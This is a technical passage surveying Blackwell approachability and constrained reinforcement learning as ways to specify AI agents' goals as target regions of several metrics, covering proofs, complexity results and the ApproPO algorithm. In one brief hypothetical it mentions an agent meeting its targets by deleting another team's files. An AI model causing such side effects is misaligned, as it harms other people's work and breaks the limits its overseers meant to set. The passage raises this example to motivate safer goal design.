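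Abernethy and colleagues prove that the two tests agree. Suppose first that an agent that knows $y$ can always reply so that the payoff vector lies in the region. Each direction $u$ defines a game with the single payoff $u\cdot r(x,y)$, which the agent wants to keep low. The agent's reply keeps this payoff at or below $h_S(u)$. Since the game has only one payoff, the minimax theorem applies, so some mixed action keeps the payoff that low against every opponent, as the half-space test requires.

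Now suppose the agent has no reply to some mixed action $y_0$. The payoffs the agent can get against $y_0$ form a convex set that doesn't touch the region, so a flat surface separates the two. The half-space on the region's side contains the whole region and none of those payoffs, so the agent can't enforce it, and the half-space test also fails. *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* (Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto, 2023) has a shorter proof for cone-shaped regions, which applies a general version of the minimax theorem twice.

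If the opponent plays the same $y_0$ in every round, the agent's long-run average stays in the set of payoffs available against $y_0$, which is some distance from the region. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) therefore states the theorem as a strict alternative. Either the agent can approach the region, or the opponent can keep the average at least a certain distance away from it.

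The truck that carries medicine to two villages shows how easily a region can fail. Suppose that landslides may close the road to the second village. If they close it every week, no reply delivers anything there, so the agent can't guarantee 1.5 crates per village. It doesn't matter that such bad luck is very unlikely, because the theorem ignores probabilities that the agent can't rely on. (Testing every possible mixed action of the opponent can also take a great deal of computation.)

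The theorem also depends on the region being convex. Bernstein and Shimkin (2013), in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, note that if a region passes the reply test but isn't convex, the agent can still approach its convex hull, which is the region together with all weighted averages of its points. For the household that wants ten apples or ten oranges but no mixture, an average of five of each could satisfy this guarantee. The strict alternative also fails if the agent can't observe the opponent's moves properly. Flesch, Laraki and Perchet (2016), in *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games*, mention an example by Perchet of a convex region that the agent can't approach and the opponent can't block under such limited observation.

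### Steering the average

Blackwell's proof comes with a strategy. In every round, the agent does the following:

1. It computes its average payoff so far, $\bar r_t$. If this lies in the region, it may play anything.
2. Otherwise it finds the point $\pi_t$ of the region that is closest to $\bar r_t$. This is called the projection.
3. It takes the direction of the gap, $u_t=\bar r_t-\pi_t$.
4. It scores each possible payoff $r$ by $u_t\cdot r$ and plays the mixed action whose worst-case score is lowest.

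The last step is an ordinary minimax problem with a single payoff, which a linear program can solve. No point of the region extends further in the direction $u_t$ than $\pi_t$, so the half-space test guarantees a worst-case score of at most $u_t\cdot\pi_t$. The next payoff therefore falls on the region's side of the flat surface through $\pi_t$.

In the power plant example, the strategy is very simple. If average output has been too high, the agent plays 0, and if it has been too low, the agent plays 1. Suppose demand is always 0.8 and the agent happens to start with 0:

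| Round | Output | Demand | Average so far | Distance from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | (0, 0.8) | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | (0.67, 0.8) | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | (0.75, 0.8) | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0 |

To see how fast this works in general, let $\delta_t$ be the distance from the region after $t$ rounds, and follow the argument in Perchet's survey. The new average is $\bar r_{t+1}=(t\,\bar r_t+r_{t+1})/(t+1)$. Its distance from the region is at most its distance from the old projection $\pi_t$, so

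$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le\frac{t^2\delta_t^2+\lVert r_{t+1}-\pi_t\rVert^2+2t\,(\bar r_t-\pi_t)\cdot(r_{t+1}-\pi_t)}{(t+1)^2}.$$

The last product in the numerator is never positive, because step 4 puts $r_{t+1}$ on the right side of the surface. Let $D$ be the largest distance between a possible payoff and a point of the region (after cutting off any part of the region that no average can reach). Then

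$$(t+1)^2\delta_{t+1}^2\le t^2\delta_t^2+D^2.$$

The quantity $t^2\delta_t^2$ grows by at most $D^2$ per round. After $T$ rounds it is at most $TD^2$, which gives

$$\delta_T\le\frac{D}{\sqrt T}.$$

Reducing the bound to a tenth of its size therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds, and reducing it to 1 percent of $D$ takes 10,000 rounds. The calculation averages each round's payoff over the agent's own random draws. Shimkin notes that the randomness of the actual draws adds an error of the same order. He also proves that the same strategy gets much closer to the rate $1/T$ when the region has a smooth boundary, like a disc.

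The strategy also works when the agent makes some mistakes. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026) show in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* that if the agent fails to enforce the required half-space in $m$ rounds, the bound on the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+2m}$. Twelve failures make the bound five times as large, but it still shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

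The proof doesn't require the agent to maximize in step 4. Any action that ensures the next payoff lands in the half-space will do, not only the one that does best in the worst case. Suppose a heater's thermostat can be set anywhere from 5 to 35 degrees, the weather shifts the room's temperature by up to 2 degrees either way, and the average should lie between 19 and 22. When the average is above 22, the minimax action is to set the heater to 5 degrees. But any setting up to 20 keeps the room at or below 22, so a designer can choose 20 and keep the same bound. In the power plant game, however, only an output of 0 enforces $x\le y$ against every possible demand, so the strategy jumps between the extremes even though the copying strategy would also work, with smoother output.

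The projection can be hard to compute when the region has a complicated shape, so Bernstein and Shimkin designed an algorithm that avoids it. In each round, the algorithm instead calculates a reply to one particular mixed action of the opponent. After $T$ rounds, the average payoff is at most $\rho/\sqrt T$ away from the region, where $\rho$ is the largest distance between two possible payoffs.

### Learning without regret

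An agent with a single reward also can't guarantee itself any particular total in an unpredictable environment, because the opponent may make the reward zero in every round. Researchers therefore compare the agent's total reward with what it would have received by always playing the single action that turned out best. The difference is called regret, and a no-regret algorithm brings the average regret per round toward zero as the game goes on.

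This goal can itself be expressed as a target region. The agent has one metric for each action $a'$, which measures how much more $a'$ would have earned in that round than the action it played. The agent has no regret if the average of every metric is at most zero, so the region contains all vectors with no positive entry. The region passes the reply test because an agent that knows the opponent's probabilities can play the best action against them, so no alternative would have earned more in expectation.

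Blackwell's strategy for this region has a simple form called regret matching. The agent plays each action with a probability proportional to that action's positive regret so far. If the agent would have earned 3 more points by always playing A, 1 more by always playing B, and fewer points than it did by always playing any other action, it plays A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. Kwon and colleagues report that modern variants of regret matching give state-of-the-art results in solving large games such as poker.

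Abernethy and colleagues proved the converse, that any no-regret algorithm for a standard class of problems can be turned into a method for approaching convex regions. Those problems are called online linear optimization. In each round the learner picks a point from a convex set and then pays a cost that is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates. Shimkin gives a more direct version of the construction, using convex cost functions. It starts from the duality result that Miryoosefi and Jin also use, applied here to the average payoff:

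$$\operatorname{dist}(\bar r_T,S)=\max_{\lVert w\rVert\le1}\left[w\cdot\bar r_T-h_S(w)\right].$$

In each round, the no-regret algorithm proposes a direction $w_t$, and the agent plays an action that keeps $w_t\cdot r_t$ at or below $h_S(w_t)$. The algorithm's score for the round is $w_t\cdot r_t-h_S(w_t)$, so it is never positive. By the formula, the best fixed direction in hindsight would have an average score equal to the distance from the region. The no-regret guarantee limits how far the algorithm's average can fall below this score, so the distance is at most the regret per round.

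The weights in $w_t$ change from round to round, as they do in Miryoosefi and Jin's method, so the agent isn't maximizing any fixed reward. It only has to keep each score from becoming positive.

Translating between regions and regret can also slow convergence. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows that in some games the agent can keep its average exactly inside the region, yet the matching regret problem has unavoidable regret. In the other direction, using the standard method to turn a regret problem with $K$ actions into a region problem gives a total regret of order $\sqrt{TK}$, when $\sqrt{T\log K}$ is possible. For a thousand actions, and ignoring constants, the first is about twelve times the second. This loss comes from using Euclidean distance, and in many problems it can be avoided by measuring distance as the largest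 error in any one metric. Dann and colleagues also found a broader kind of regret that matches approachability without any loss of speed. Some problems of this kind can't be rewritten as standard regret problems by any linear transformation, which suggests that regions can express more than standard regret can.

### Copying as gradient descent

Lee and colleagues added another equivalence in 2026, with a goal called gradient equilibrium. The gradient of a loss indicates how the loss changes when the learner adjusts its decision slightly. In ordinary optimization, the learner looks for a decision where the gradient is zero. Gradient equilibrium only requires that the gradients average to zero over time, even if the loss function changes every round.

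The power plant fits this description. Let the loss in each round be $\tfrac12(x_t-y_t)^2$, so that the gradient is $x_t-y_t$. The gradients average out to zero exactly when average output matches average demand, which again puts the average payoff on the diagonal. The usual algorithm is gradient descent with a constant step size $\eta$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,(x_t-y_t).$$

With $\eta=1$, this becomes $x_{t+1}=y_t$, the strategy of copying the last move. With $\eta=0.1$, output moves only a tenth of the way toward the latest demand at each step. Adding up the steps shows that average output and average demand then differ by at most $1/(\eta T)$, or $10/T$. The plant runs more smoothly, but it takes ten times as long to guarantee the same accuracy as with $\eta=1$.

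In general, Lee and colleagues treat the negative gradients as vector payoffs and the single point zero as the region. Any algorithm that approaches regions then also reaches gradient equilibrium. Conversely, an algorithm for gradient equilibrium can propose the directions $w_t$ in which the agent should steer. Both conversions preserve the error rates up to a constant factor. One practical benefit is a set of regret-minimizing algorithms that require neither step-size tuning nor advance knowledge of the number of rounds.

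The equivalence is between algorithms, and an agent can still meet one goal while missing the other. Suppose demand alternates between 0 and 1, and the plant always produces the previous round's demand. Its output is wrong by 1 in every round, which gives a loss of 0.5, while a constant output of 0.5 would lose only 0.125 per round. The plant's regret therefore keeps growing, even though its gradients average out to zero (gradient equilibrium) and it reaches the diagonal.

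### What an average leaves open

With alternating demand, the payoff in every round is either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. These are the two points of the square furthest from the diagonal, but their average lies on it. A town would have a blackout every other hour, though a large battery might prevent this.

An agent can also achieve the right average without the skill that the average was meant to measure. A weather forecaster is called calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast is 30 percent, and likewise for every other forecast. Calibration is a region of average errors, and it passes the reply test because a forecaster who knew the chance of rain could announce the nearest round number. By Blackwell's theorem, a forecaster who randomizes can therefore stay calibrated in any weather, and Abernethy and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for doing so. Perchet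 notes that this can count as a negative result, because someone who knows nothing about the weather can imitate an expert. The algorithm satisfies the stated objective but is of little use to someone who wants an informed forecast.

These problems are tolerable when later rounds can make up for earlier ones. This is always possible in Blackwell's game because every round offers the same actions and payoffs. Flesch and colleagues study games in which certain moves, if either player makes them, force both players to repeat their current actions forever. One of their motivating examples is a clinical trial that compares two treatments until the doctors choose one for all remaining patients.

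Say an agent has two actions, both final, which are worth $-1$ and $1$, and the target is 0. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its expected payoff is 0, but its actual payoff will be $-1$ or $1$ forever. In Blackwell's ordinary games, reaching a convex region in expectation is equivalent to actually reaching it in the long run, because chance variation averages out. When moves are final, expected and actual outcomes differ as much as they did for a single shopping trip.

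If only the opponent can end the game, the agent needs a stronger version of the reply test. For every mixture $y$ of the opponent's ordinary moves, there must be an $x$ with

$$r(x,y)\in S\quad\text{and}\quad r(x,j^*)\in S\ \text{ for every final move } j^*.$$

The agent has to play each round as if the game might stop there. Flesch and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a strategy that works when the number of rounds is unknown. Suppose a breakdown can freeze the power plant and the town at their current output and demand, with demand at either 0 or 1. No output matches both, so the plant can no longer guarantee the diagonal. If the user widens the region to allow a gap of up to 0.5, a constant output of 0.5 restores the guarantee and keeps the plant in the region in every round, which copying doesn't ensure.

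If only the agent can make the final move, the ordinary reply test is still enough, provided the agent knows in advance how long the game will last. Otherwise, there are regions it can't guarantee, even though it could reach them in a game of any fixed length.

Kwon and colleagues build irreversibility into the region. They study games that have a single payoff and can enter a permanent state. One metric measures the payoff in each round, and another measures the danger of entering a bad permanent state. Their version of Blackwell's strategy changes the metrics' weights over time, so that one average can converge faster than the other. This produces nearly optimal play in any sufficiently long game. The approach is a promising way to handle irreversible harm, but it assumes the agent knows how likely each pair of actions is to lead to a permanent state, which may be the hardest thing to learn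 in an unfamiliar environment.

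## How hard is it to tell whether a region can be reached?

Blackwell's theorem gives a condition for whether a region is approachable, meaning that an agent can guarantee reaching it. Checking that condition is NP-hard and can take far more computation than playing the game. If the region is already known to be approachable, the agent can follow Blackwell's strategy, which takes one projection and one linear program per round, as Perchet notes. A linear program is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and standard software can handle very large ones.

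A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge family of well-known problems, including many in scheduling, packing and logic. A method is fast, or polynomial, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Nobody has found a polynomial method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

### One direction or all of them

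Blackwell's half-space test has to hold in every direction, and there are infinitely many. *Non-Stochastic CDF Estimation Using Threshold Queries* (2023) points out that a linear program can check any single direction. During play, the agent needs to check only one direction per round.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *Approachability in repeated games*, studied the problem from the opponent's side. To keep the agent out of the region, the opponent needs a mixed action $q$ and a direction $d$ such that everything the agent can do against $q$ lands too far along $d$. If the target is the single point 0, this means

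$$d\cdot M(a,q)>0\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ of the agent},$$

where $M(a,q)$ is the expected payoff vector. For the truck whose road may be blocked by landslides, $q$ is "close the road every week" and $d$ points toward fewer crates for the second village. Once someone names this pair, it is easy to check that it works.

Finding such a pair is harder. The inequalities are linear in either $d$ or $q$ when the other is fixed. When both are unknown, the inequalities contain products such as $d_1q_2$, so linear programming no longer applies.

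### Turning a logic puzzle into a game

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the search is NP-hard by starting from a puzzle called 3-satisfiability. The puzzle has $n$ statements, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the statements satisfies every clause. With 100 statements, there are about $10^{30}$ assignments to try.

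Mannor and Tsitsiklis translate any puzzle of this kind into a game that the opponent can block exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Every statement $i$ gets two metrics and two opponent moves, one of each for "true" and one of each for "false". Let $t_i$ and $f_i$ be the two matching coordinates of $d$, which must be positive, and let $p_i$ and $r_i$ be the probabilities of the two moves. Let $d_0$ be the sum of all the coordinates. The agent has one action for each inequality that the opponent must satisfy. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes

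$$t_A+t_B+f_C>\frac{d_0}{n},$$

so at least one of the three coordinates must be larger than $d_0/3n$. Another inequality prevents cheating:

$$t_i\,p_i+f_i\,r_i<\frac{d_0}{3n}\,(p_i+r_i).$$

A weighted average of $t_i$ and $f_i$ must be below $d_0/3n$, so the two can't both be large. Without this requirement, the opponent could count a statement as true in one clause and false in another. If the opponent has a blocking pair, we can therefore solve the puzzle by calling each statement true when $t_i\ge f_i$.

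The translation also works in the other direction. Given a solution to the puzzle, the opponent sets two coordinates for each statement, giving 10 to the one that matches the statement's truth value in the solution and 1 to the other, so $d_0/n=11$. A clause with at least one correct part sums to at least $10+1+1=12$, which is enough, while a clause with none would reach only 3. For each statement, the opponent then plays the move for the large coordinate with probability $1/(10n)$ and the move for the small one with probability $9/(10n)$. The weighted average is 1.9, which is below $11/3$.

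A puzzle with 100 statements and 400 clauses becomes a game with 200 metrics, 200 opponent moves and 700 agent actions. The game is only a few times larger than the puzzle, so a fast test for approachability would solve the puzzle quickly.

The target in this proof is a single point, so the problem can be hard even when the region has a simple shape. Nearly the same proof works when the user only sets a minimum for each metric, as Simon proposed. But the number of metrics and each side's number of actions grow with the size of the puzzle. Mannor and Tsitsiklis leave open whether the exact problem stays hard when one of these numbers is fixed.

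### When one side sees the other's move

In Blackwell's game both players act at the same time, so the opponent may know the agent's probabilities but not the action it draws. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also consider an opponent who sees the action before replying, and who would therefore win every round of rock-paper-scissors.

This opponent doesn't need to randomize. To block the agent, it needs a direction and, for each of the agent's actions, one reply that goes too far in that direction. Deciding whether these exist is still NP-hard, even if the target is a single point and the opponent has only two moves. With 100 agent actions and two possible replies to each, the opponent has about $10^{30}$ complete plans. For a small number of metrics $k$, though, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an exact test that checks only $k+1$ of the agent's actions at a time. With two metrics, there are at most $200^3$,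 or 8 million, combinations to check. With 20 metrics, the bound is about $2\times10^{48}$.

If the opponent moves first and the agent sees the move, the test is easy for any number of metrics. For each opponent move, a linear program checks whether the agent has a reply, possibly a random one, that lands in the region. If every move has such a reply, the region is approachable. Otherwise, the opponent can keep the agent out of the region by repeating a move that has none.

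### Checking finitely many directions

Mannor and Tsitsiklis offer an approximate test for the game with simultaneous moves. The user picks two tolerances, $\varepsilon_1<\varepsilon_2$, and the test reports either that the opponent can keep the average more than $\varepsilon_1$ away from the region, or that the agent can bring it to within $\varepsilon_2$. When both are true, the test may report either.

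The test checks a finite set of directions, chosen so that every possible direction is close to one in the set. For each direction $d$, one linear program finds how far the region, widened by $\varepsilon_1$, extends along $d$. Another finds how far along $d$ the opponent can force the payoff. If the opponent can force it beyond the widened region in any tested direction, the agent can't guarantee the smaller tolerance, $\varepsilon_1$. If the opponent can't do so in any of them, the agent can guarantee the larger tolerance, $\varepsilon_2$, because the gap between the two tolerances is large enough to account for the untested directions.

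The running time is polynomial in the number of actions and in the complexity of the region, but exponential in the number of metrics. The number of directions is of the order

$$\left(\frac{R}{\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1}\right)^k,$$

where $R$ depends on the size of the payoffs and of the region. Suppose that the required precision calls for a grid with ten steps for each metric, and that a computer checks a thousand directions per second:

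| Metrics | Directions to check | Time needed | Increase in work if the steps are half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 times |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100 seconds | 32 times |
| 20 | $10^{20}$ | about 3 billion years | about a million times |

Repeating the test with different tolerances also shows roughly how close to the region the agent can guarantee to get. Each repetition cuts the remaining range of possible answers by a third, so twelve are enough to narrow it to a hundredth of its original width. The repetitions take little computation compared with adding metrics.

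This complicates the safety argument for regions. When an agent satisfies its region by deleting another team's files, the natural remedy is to add a metric for that kind of harm. But if the grid divides each metric into ten steps, each new metric makes the approximate test take ten times as much computation. A designer who wants to rule out twenty kinds of damage can still write down the region, but can't use this test to find out whether the agent can guarantee reaching it.

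### When choosing an action is already too hard

Blackwell's strategy also requires the agent to solve the minimax problem in each round. This may be unrealistic when an action is itself a complicated plan, such as a round trip through every town on a map. Finding the best such plan can be NP-hard, so the agent may have to use an approximation algorithm. For the round trip, an algorithm with a ratio of $\alpha=1.5$ always returns a route at most one and a half times as long as the shortest one.

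Garber and Massalha (2025), in *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, study what the agent can still guarantee. The metrics are now losses, such as hours and fuel. A small example shows that the agent cannot guarantee reaching the original region scaled up by $\alpha$.

Suppose the agent may choose any number $x$ between 1 and $\alpha$, and the opponent has only one move, $y=1$. The losses are $(x,y)$ and the target is the single point $(1,1)$. An agent with full access to its options would reach the target by playing 1. But suppose it can find options only through an algorithm that always returns $\alpha$. This algorithm satisfies an approximation ratio of $\alpha$, since the smallest option is 1. The agent's losses are then $(\alpha,1)$ in every round, which misses both the target and the scaled target $(\alpha,\alpha)$, because the second coordinate is still 1.

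Garber and Massalha therefore enlarge the scaled region to what they call its downward closure, which includes every point that is at least as low in every metric as some point in the region. In the example it contains all pairs in which neither loss exceeds $\alpha$, including $(\alpha,1)$. They prove that if the original region is approachable, the agent can approach the enlarged one at the usual rate, with a distance of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds.

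In the proof, the agent tracks two choices in each round, an ideal one that may not be available and a real one whose losses are no larger in any metric. The average losses of the ideal choices approach the scaled region, so the average losses of the real choices end up at or below a point close to it. Finding each pair takes a number of calls to the approximation algorithm proportional to $T$, so $T$ rounds take on the order of $T^2$ calls, or about a million for a thousand rounds, ignoring constants. If the opponent's options are also hard to search, the agent needs on the order of $T^3$ calls for its own options and $T^2$ for the opponent's, and the region grows by both approximation ratios.

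These guarantees assume that losses are never negative and that a smaller loss is never worse. These assumptions fit fuel and accidents, and a limit of zero accidents stays at zero when scaled. But they don't fit regions with limits on both sides. If a user wants a room between 19 and 22 degrees and $\alpha$ is 1.5, the scaled range runs from 28.5 to 33 degrees, and its downward closure includes everything colder, so an agent could meet the guarantee in a freezing room. For "exactly ten pieces of fruit", the guarantee would allow anything from none to fifteen. Garber and Massalha's result therefore doesn't cover the goals that differ most from ordinary maximization.

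### Without an opponent

The problem becomes much easier when the agent faces a known Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, as it does in the work of Dima and colleagues. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, set out the standard linear program. Its unknowns are the probabilities $q_h(s,a)$ that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. They can't be negative, and they have to obey a conservation rule:

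$$\sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a').$$

The left side is the probability of being in $s$ at step $h$, and the right side is the probability of arriving there from the previous step. At the first step, all the probability sits on the starting state. The expected total of metric $i$ is then a weighted sum of the unknowns,

$$\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,f_i(s,a),$$

where $f_i(s,a)$ is the expected change in the metric. The user's limits become extra linear inequalities. If the program has a solution, the agent can read its policy from it, by taking action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $q_h(s,a)/\sum_b q_h(s,b)$. If there is no solution, no policy reaches the region.

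Suppose a task has 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps. The program then has 500,000 unknowns and 50,000 conservation equations. Upper and lower limits on 20 metrics add only 40 inequalities, whereas the same 20 metrics meant $10^{20}$ directions in the game against an opponent.

A similar method works for some goals with probability thresholds. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) considers properties such as "every request eventually receives a response", each with its own minimum probability, and shows how to decide whether one policy can meet all the minimums in time polynomial in the size of the process. For a threshold on a metric's total, the state would also need a running tally, which can make the process much larger. The paper also proves that even with two goals, the boundary of what is feasible can have too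 many corners to list in polynomial time. A user can therefore quickly check one proposed region, but can't always quickly compute an exact map of all the regions that would work.

The linear program works only if the policy may be random and the limits apply to expected totals. If the user forbids randomness, the problem is NP-hard again, as *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) recounts, although the paper gives a polynomial-time method for approximate solutions. The problem is also hard if every run must stay within the limits. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies budgets that an agent may not exceed at any moment, such as a car's fuel. Finding any policy that respects two such budgets is NP-hard.

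To see why, suppose three crates weigh 5, 4 and 3 tonnes and a truck has two compartments that hold 6 tonnes each. An agent that tosses a coin for each crate puts an expected 6 tonnes in each compartment, so it meets both limits on average. But no actual loading meets both, because each compartment would have to hold exactly 6 tonnes and no combination of these crates weighs that. Deciding whether a long list of weights can be split into two equal totals is a classic NP-hard problem. McMahan and Zhu show that the task becomes manageable if the numbers have only a few digits, or if the user tolerates a small overrun.

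### An AI among people

An AI that works among people fits neither extreme. People learn from what the AI does and change their behavior. A supplier who notices that a purchasing agent always accepts the third offer will stop making good first offers. A linear program based on last year's suppliers could then classify a region as reachable when it no longer is. But most suppliers aren't trying to push the agent's averages out of its region, and planning as if they were may rule out goals the agent could achieve in practice. The worst case is a better model for fraud and hacking, where someone does look for the weakest direction.

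*Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) covers an intermediate case. The agent must do well against any opponent, but it gets a stronger guarantee if the opponent turns out to use only some of its options. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which ones.

Suppose a bad road destroys part of every load bound for the second village. A total loss would rule out the guarantee of 1.5 crates per village, just as the landslides did. But if the loss never exceeds 40 percent, driving to the first village with probability 0.375 is enough, since the second village then receives an average of at least $4\times0.625\times0.6=1.5$ crates. An opportunistic agent that sees the losses afterwards will approach the region without being told the 40 percent limit.

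The efficient algorithm of Marinov and colleagues is slower than Blackwell's strategy. After $T$ rounds, the distance shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so, ignoring constants, the algorithm needs 10,000 rounds to reduce the distance to a tenth, while Blackwell's strategy needs 100. It is still a large improvement on the first algorithm for this problem, from 2014, which needed a number of rounds exponential in the dimension of the opponent's options. If the opponent may also make occasional exceptions, the new methods generally take time exponential in the number of metrics.

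All of these games start afresh in every round, but an AI's actions often change what it can do next. Brenguier and Forejt (2016), in *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games*, add an opponent to a process with many states. In their example, a controller heats the rooms of a house while the opponent decides which doors are open, and the metrics are energy and comfort. Earlier work could only approximate what the controller can guarantee, but Brenguier and Forejt prove that an algorithm can decide this exactly for two metrics if the game is certain to end. Their proof doesn't extend to three metrics, so an exact algorithm, even a very slow one, may not be available for an AI with many metrics in a changing environment.

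The hardness results apply to methods that must work for every game, and a particular game may be easy. For example, the region for learning without regret passes Blackwell's test whatever the payoffs are. A designer can also start from the agent's replies instead of the region. Marinov and colleagues explain that if the designer chooses a reply to each mixed action of the opponent, the agent can approach the set of all weighted averages of the resulting payoffs. This avoids the test, but the designer still must find replies whose results the user would accept.

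An agent can also start playing without knowing whether its region is approachable. *Approachability in unknown games* (2014) warns that good results against one opponent don't prove that the region is approachable in general. A failure can sometimes prove that it isn't. The linear program that picks the agent's action also tests one half-space, and if no action can enforce it, the designer knows that the region can't be reached in the worst case. But the agent only tests the directions in which its average has strayed. Suppliers who cooperate for a thousand rounds may never push the average in a direction that the agent can't defend, and they can still do so later.

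## How does an agent plan or learn its way into the region?

Agents that don't know the probabilities of their environment can't use a linear program and have to learn from experience. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) introduces ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimization) for such agents. The planning algorithm by Dima and colleagues assumes known probabilities, as the linear program does, but leaves the agent a choice of actions at every step.

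### Learning with changing weights

ApproPO turns the search for a policy into a game. One player proposes weights for the metrics, and the other answers with a policy that does well under those weights. Suppose again that a truck can bring four crates of medicine to only one of two villages, and that each village should get at least 1.5 crates in expectation. Let $z$ be the vector of shortages, so that a trip to the first village gives $z=(-2.5,\,1.5)$, where the negative number is a surplus. The region contains every vector of expected shortages without a positive entry, so the duality formula for the distance simplifies to

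$$\operatorname{dist}(z,\mathcal{E})=\max_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\lVert\lambda\rVert\le 1}\lambda\cdot z.$$

The policy player tries to make $\lambda\cdot z$ small, and the weight player tries to make it large. Each round has four steps:

1. The weight player proposes weights $\lambda_t$.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximize the scalar reward $-\lambda_t\cdot z$.
3. The agent runs this policy several times and averages the shortages, which gives an estimate $\hat z_t$.
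4. The weight player moves to $\lambda_t+\eta\hat z_t$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, or to the nearest permissible weights. This raises the weight of whatever fell short.

After the last round, the agent uses a mixed policy that draws from all the policies collected so far. For the truck, with starting weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and a step size of 0.1, the first four rounds look like this:

| Round | Weights | Reward for driving to the first village | Reward for driving to the second village | Choice | Average crates so far |
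|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.65 | 0.25 | first | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.55) | −0.2 | 1.0 | second | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.55 | 0.15 | first | (2.67, 1.33) |
| 4 | (0.15, 0.45) | −0.3 | 0.9 | second | (2, 2) |

The collection now holds two trips to each village, so a random draw gives each village two crates in expectation.

The update in step 4 is a no-regret algorithm, and the distance from the region is at most its regret per round, plus errors. Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the mixed policy's expected totals $\bar z$ satisfy

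$$\operatorname{dist}(\bar z,\mathcal{E})\le d^*+\frac{Z}{\sqrt T}+\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_1.$$

Here $d^*$ is the smallest distance that any mixed policy can achieve, which is zero if the region is reachable, and $Z$ is the largest possible size of an estimated total. The errors of the two learning steps are $\varepsilon_0$, how far a trained policy may fall short of the maximum reward, and $\varepsilon_1$, the error in measuring its totals. For the truck, $Z$ is about 2.9, so even with perfect training the theorem guarantees a distance of 0.1 only after 850 rounds, although the coin toss appeared after two rounds. More rounds don't reduce $\varepsilon_0$ or $\varepsilon_1$, so a weak learner keeps the agent outside the region however long it trains.

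The theorem applies to cones, which are regions that contain all sums and all nonnegative multiples of their points. Most regions, unlike "no shortages", are not cones. To handle a bounded convex region, the algorithm adds a metric with a constant value $\kappa$ and takes all nonnegative multiples of the extended region, which form a cone. A larger $\kappa$ distorts distances less but raises the bound, so the algorithm needs more rounds.

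### Does the learner have to maximize?

As with Blackwell's strategy, the learner in step 2 doesn't have to maximize its reward. Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that if some policy reaches the region, then for any weights some policy earns a reward of at least zero, and any such policy is good enough for the algorithm. If the learner can't find one, the algorithm reports that the region is out of reach. In practice, the learner stops as soon as its average reward over recent episodes exceeds a threshold slightly below zero.

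This can change the result. Suppose the truck can again take the slow road, which delivers 1.8 crates to each village but never has the highest weighted score. In round 1, it scores 0.27, while driving straight to the first village scores 0.65. A maximizing learner therefore never chooses the slow road. A learner that stops at any policy scoring at least zero might choose it, and the agent could then keep using it, because it scores at least zero under all permissible weights. Miryoosefi and colleagues speed up the algorithm by storing old policies and reusing any that still score high enough. But if the learner finds the direct trips before the slow road, the agent ends up tossing a coin to choose between them. ApproPO doesn't need to maximize, but it doesn't favor moderate policies either.

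Miryoosefi and colleagues tested this version on a small grid that represents the surface of Mars. A rover must cross from the top left corner to the bottom right without hitting a rock, and each move has a 5 percent chance of going in a random direction. The rover receives a small penalty for every step. They compared ApproPO with an earlier method, reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), which maximizes a reward subject to separate limits on the metrics. Both had to keep the discounted probability of hitting a rock to at most 0.2. RCPO maximized the reward under this limit, while ApproPO only had to reach a reward of −0.17, slightly less than RCPO's final result.

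Both methods met the safety limit and reached similar rewards after about 8,000 steps, averaged over 25 runs. In a third condition, ApproPO also had to spread its visits over the upper right half of the grid, keeping its visiting frequencies within 0.12 of an even spread. This raised the number of weights from 2 to 66. ApproPO found a more varied policy with a similar reward. RCPO can't express such a goal because the limit applies to many frequencies jointly. The experiment shows that ApproPO works on a small problem without extra data. But it relied on a maximizer to find out how much reward was reasonable to require, and a user without that information would have to guess.

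### Exploring once and steering continuously

ApproPO may have to train a new policy in every round, and Miryoosefi and Jin point out that it has no polynomial bound on the amount of experience it needs. In their algorithm, the agent explores only once. While exploring, it ignores the metrics and seeks out the actions whose effects it knows least about, which gives it a model of the environment. It then uses the model to plan a policy for each new set of weights, and needs only one test episode per policy to update the weights.

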